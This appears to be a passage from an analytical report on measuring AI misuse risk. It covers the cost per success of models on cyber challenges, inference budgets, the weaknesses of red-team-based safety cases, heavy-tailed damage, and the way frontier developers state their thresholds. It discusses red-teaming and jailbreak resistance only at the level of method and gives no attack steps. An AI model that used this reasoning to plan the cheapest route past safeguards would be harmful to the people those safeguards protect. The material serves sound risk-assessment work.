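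A model that was then state of the art solved a challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. The model succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, on a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, but each run cost $40.18, so a success cost more, at $965 on average. Many criminals could afford either amount, and Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved.

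An unlucky attacker will pay more than the average. If runs are independent and 1.7% of them succeed, an attacker needs 175 runs, or about $670, for a 95% chance of at least one success. An evaluation with no successes is harder to interpret. A hundred failed runs at $3.81 each are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 3%, so a success might cost as little as $129 on average. Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent before they gave up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of computing is very different from one abandoned after $2.

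This measure suits attackers who can choose among many targets and lose little by failing. It is less suitable for a state attacking one well-defended system, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. It would also leave out most of the time and resources a biological attack requires, since a wrong answer can waste weeks in a laboratory.

The cost per success also depends on how long the tester lets each run continue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million. With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost every run fails. Increasing the budget lowers the cost at first, but eventually raises it again because the extra money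 mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong.

A simple formula gives the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. This means the success rate is proportional to $\ln(b/b_0)$, where $b$ is the budget and $b_0$ is the smallest budget at which the model ever succeeds. If every run uses its full budget, then

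$$\text{cost per success}\;\propto\;\frac{b}{\ln(b/b_0)}$$

The cost per success is lowest at $b=e\,b_0$, or about 2.7 times $b_0$. At 100 times $b_0$, the success rate is 4.6 times as high as at that budget, but each success costs eight times as much. (Successful runs stop early, so the real increase in cost would be smaller.) A tester who reports the cost at one large budget can therefore overstate an attacker's cost, while one who uses only a small budget can miss that the model can solve a task. The institute recommends calculating the cost at several budgets.

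Neither measure includes severity. A success that costs $224 could expose one small company's files or shut down a hospital, and the safety case accounts for this difference only through $D$.

### Where the heavy tail reappears

Restricting a safety case to one pathway makes averages more meaningful because the requests are all steps in the same kind of project, rather than a mix of fake reviews and biological weapons. Harm comes from completed attempts, so a request matters only if it changes the chance of completing one.

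The test still counts requests equally within the pathway, and the red team may start with the easiest. If the safeguards reliably block one essential step, a team could fulfil most of the list without making the attack possible. The test would then overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues accept this error because they want a cautious estimate. They also suggest scoring a team by its results in the category where it fulfils the fewest requests.

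A heavy tail in damage causes a larger problem, because $D$ is a mean and may depend mostly on disasters that have never happened. If the tail index is low enough, $D$ is infinite unless the analyst assumes a maximum loss. In the example, doubling $D$ to $2 billion raises the added harm to $64 million, which is above the threshold. Red-teaming could not reveal such an error in $D$, because it measures only how much time the safeguards add.

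Multiplying average damage by the average chance of success also assumes that the two are unrelated. People who persist for a year may plan larger attacks than those who give up after three months. If successful attacks by the more persistent group do $3 billion of damage each and all others do $1 billion, the safeguarded assistant adds $72 million of expected damage a year instead of $32 million. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes, so the formula leaves out any extra harm from an assistant that makes successful attacks more destructive. They call the calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values.

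Very different risks can fall under the same limit $T$ on expected harm. An expected loss of $32 million a year could mean a 3.2% annual chance of a $1 billion disaster or a one in 6,250 annual chance of a $200 billion one. Many people would accept the first risk more readily than the second. A developer who agrees with them also needs a limit on the chance of very large losses.

Finally, the safety case has to show that the assistant can't raise the risk above $T$ through any pathway other than the one tested. This claim relies on expert judgment about the results of capability tests. Suppose the experts are 95% sure that they are right, and that if they are wrong, the overlooked pathways add $2 billion in harm a year. That 5% chance of error adds $100 million a year to expected harm, three times as much as the pathway that the red team spent months testing. The overlooked harm could come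 from skilled groups or states, since the test covers only novices.

### How developers state their thresholds

Clymer and colleagues' method begins by converting a developer's qualitative risk levels into numbers. Few developers have done this, partly because future risks are so uncertain. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a threshold based on likelihood and severity measures risk directly but is difficult to apply reliably given that uncertainty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers instead share an approach based on capability thresholds, the points at which a model could enable severe or catastrophic harm.

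| Developer | Threshold for misuse | Numerical limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Anthropic | Ability to help people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | None |
| Meta | Substantial contribution to a scenario that could produce a named catastrophe | None |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels, aimed at preventing severe harm | None |

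Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to using expected harm. It compares harm with a baseline without generative AI, much as the safety case does, but it doesn't specify how much additional harm is too much. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, it also has a lower level for attacks that could do "significant but not severe" harm. A model that reaches one of the higher, "critical" levels needs a safety case before external release, and Google's reviewers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

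Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds by what a model can do, with a focus on the worst outcomes. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least comparable to COVID-19. For known types of weapon, it calls for a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument will probably require evidence that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards, which is closer to a measure of effort than to a pass rate.

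Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to scenarios that could cause them. Several of its cyber scenarios take effort into account. In one, advanced AI makes it much cheaper or faster to find and exploit flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more. Meta includes an outcome only if it can identify a causal pathway to it and simulate at least part of that pathway. This makes the thresholds testable but leaves out dangers that nobody yet knows how to simulate. Meta acknowledges that there may be "unknown unknowns".

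OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives numbers for the size of a disaster but not for its probability. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets the threshold by what a model can do. In September 2026 it placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. To put this in the safety case's terms, OpenAI would also have to choose a probability. If $T$ were $50 million a year, for example, the probability of a $200 billion disaster would have to be below one in 4,000 each year.

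These documents keep changing. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Numerical thresholds exist elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that xAI defined catastrophic misuse events by expected deaths and economic damage, but this definition does not by itself limit annual expected harm.

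Thresholds based on the worst outcomes are a reasonable substitute for expected harm only if those outcomes account for most of that harm. If deaths from misuse followed the power law for terrorist attacks, with a tail index of 1.38 and a minimum of 12 deaths, events that killed more than 1,000 people would account for only about 19% of expected deaths. With an index of 0.7 and deaths capped at the world population, they would account for about 99%.
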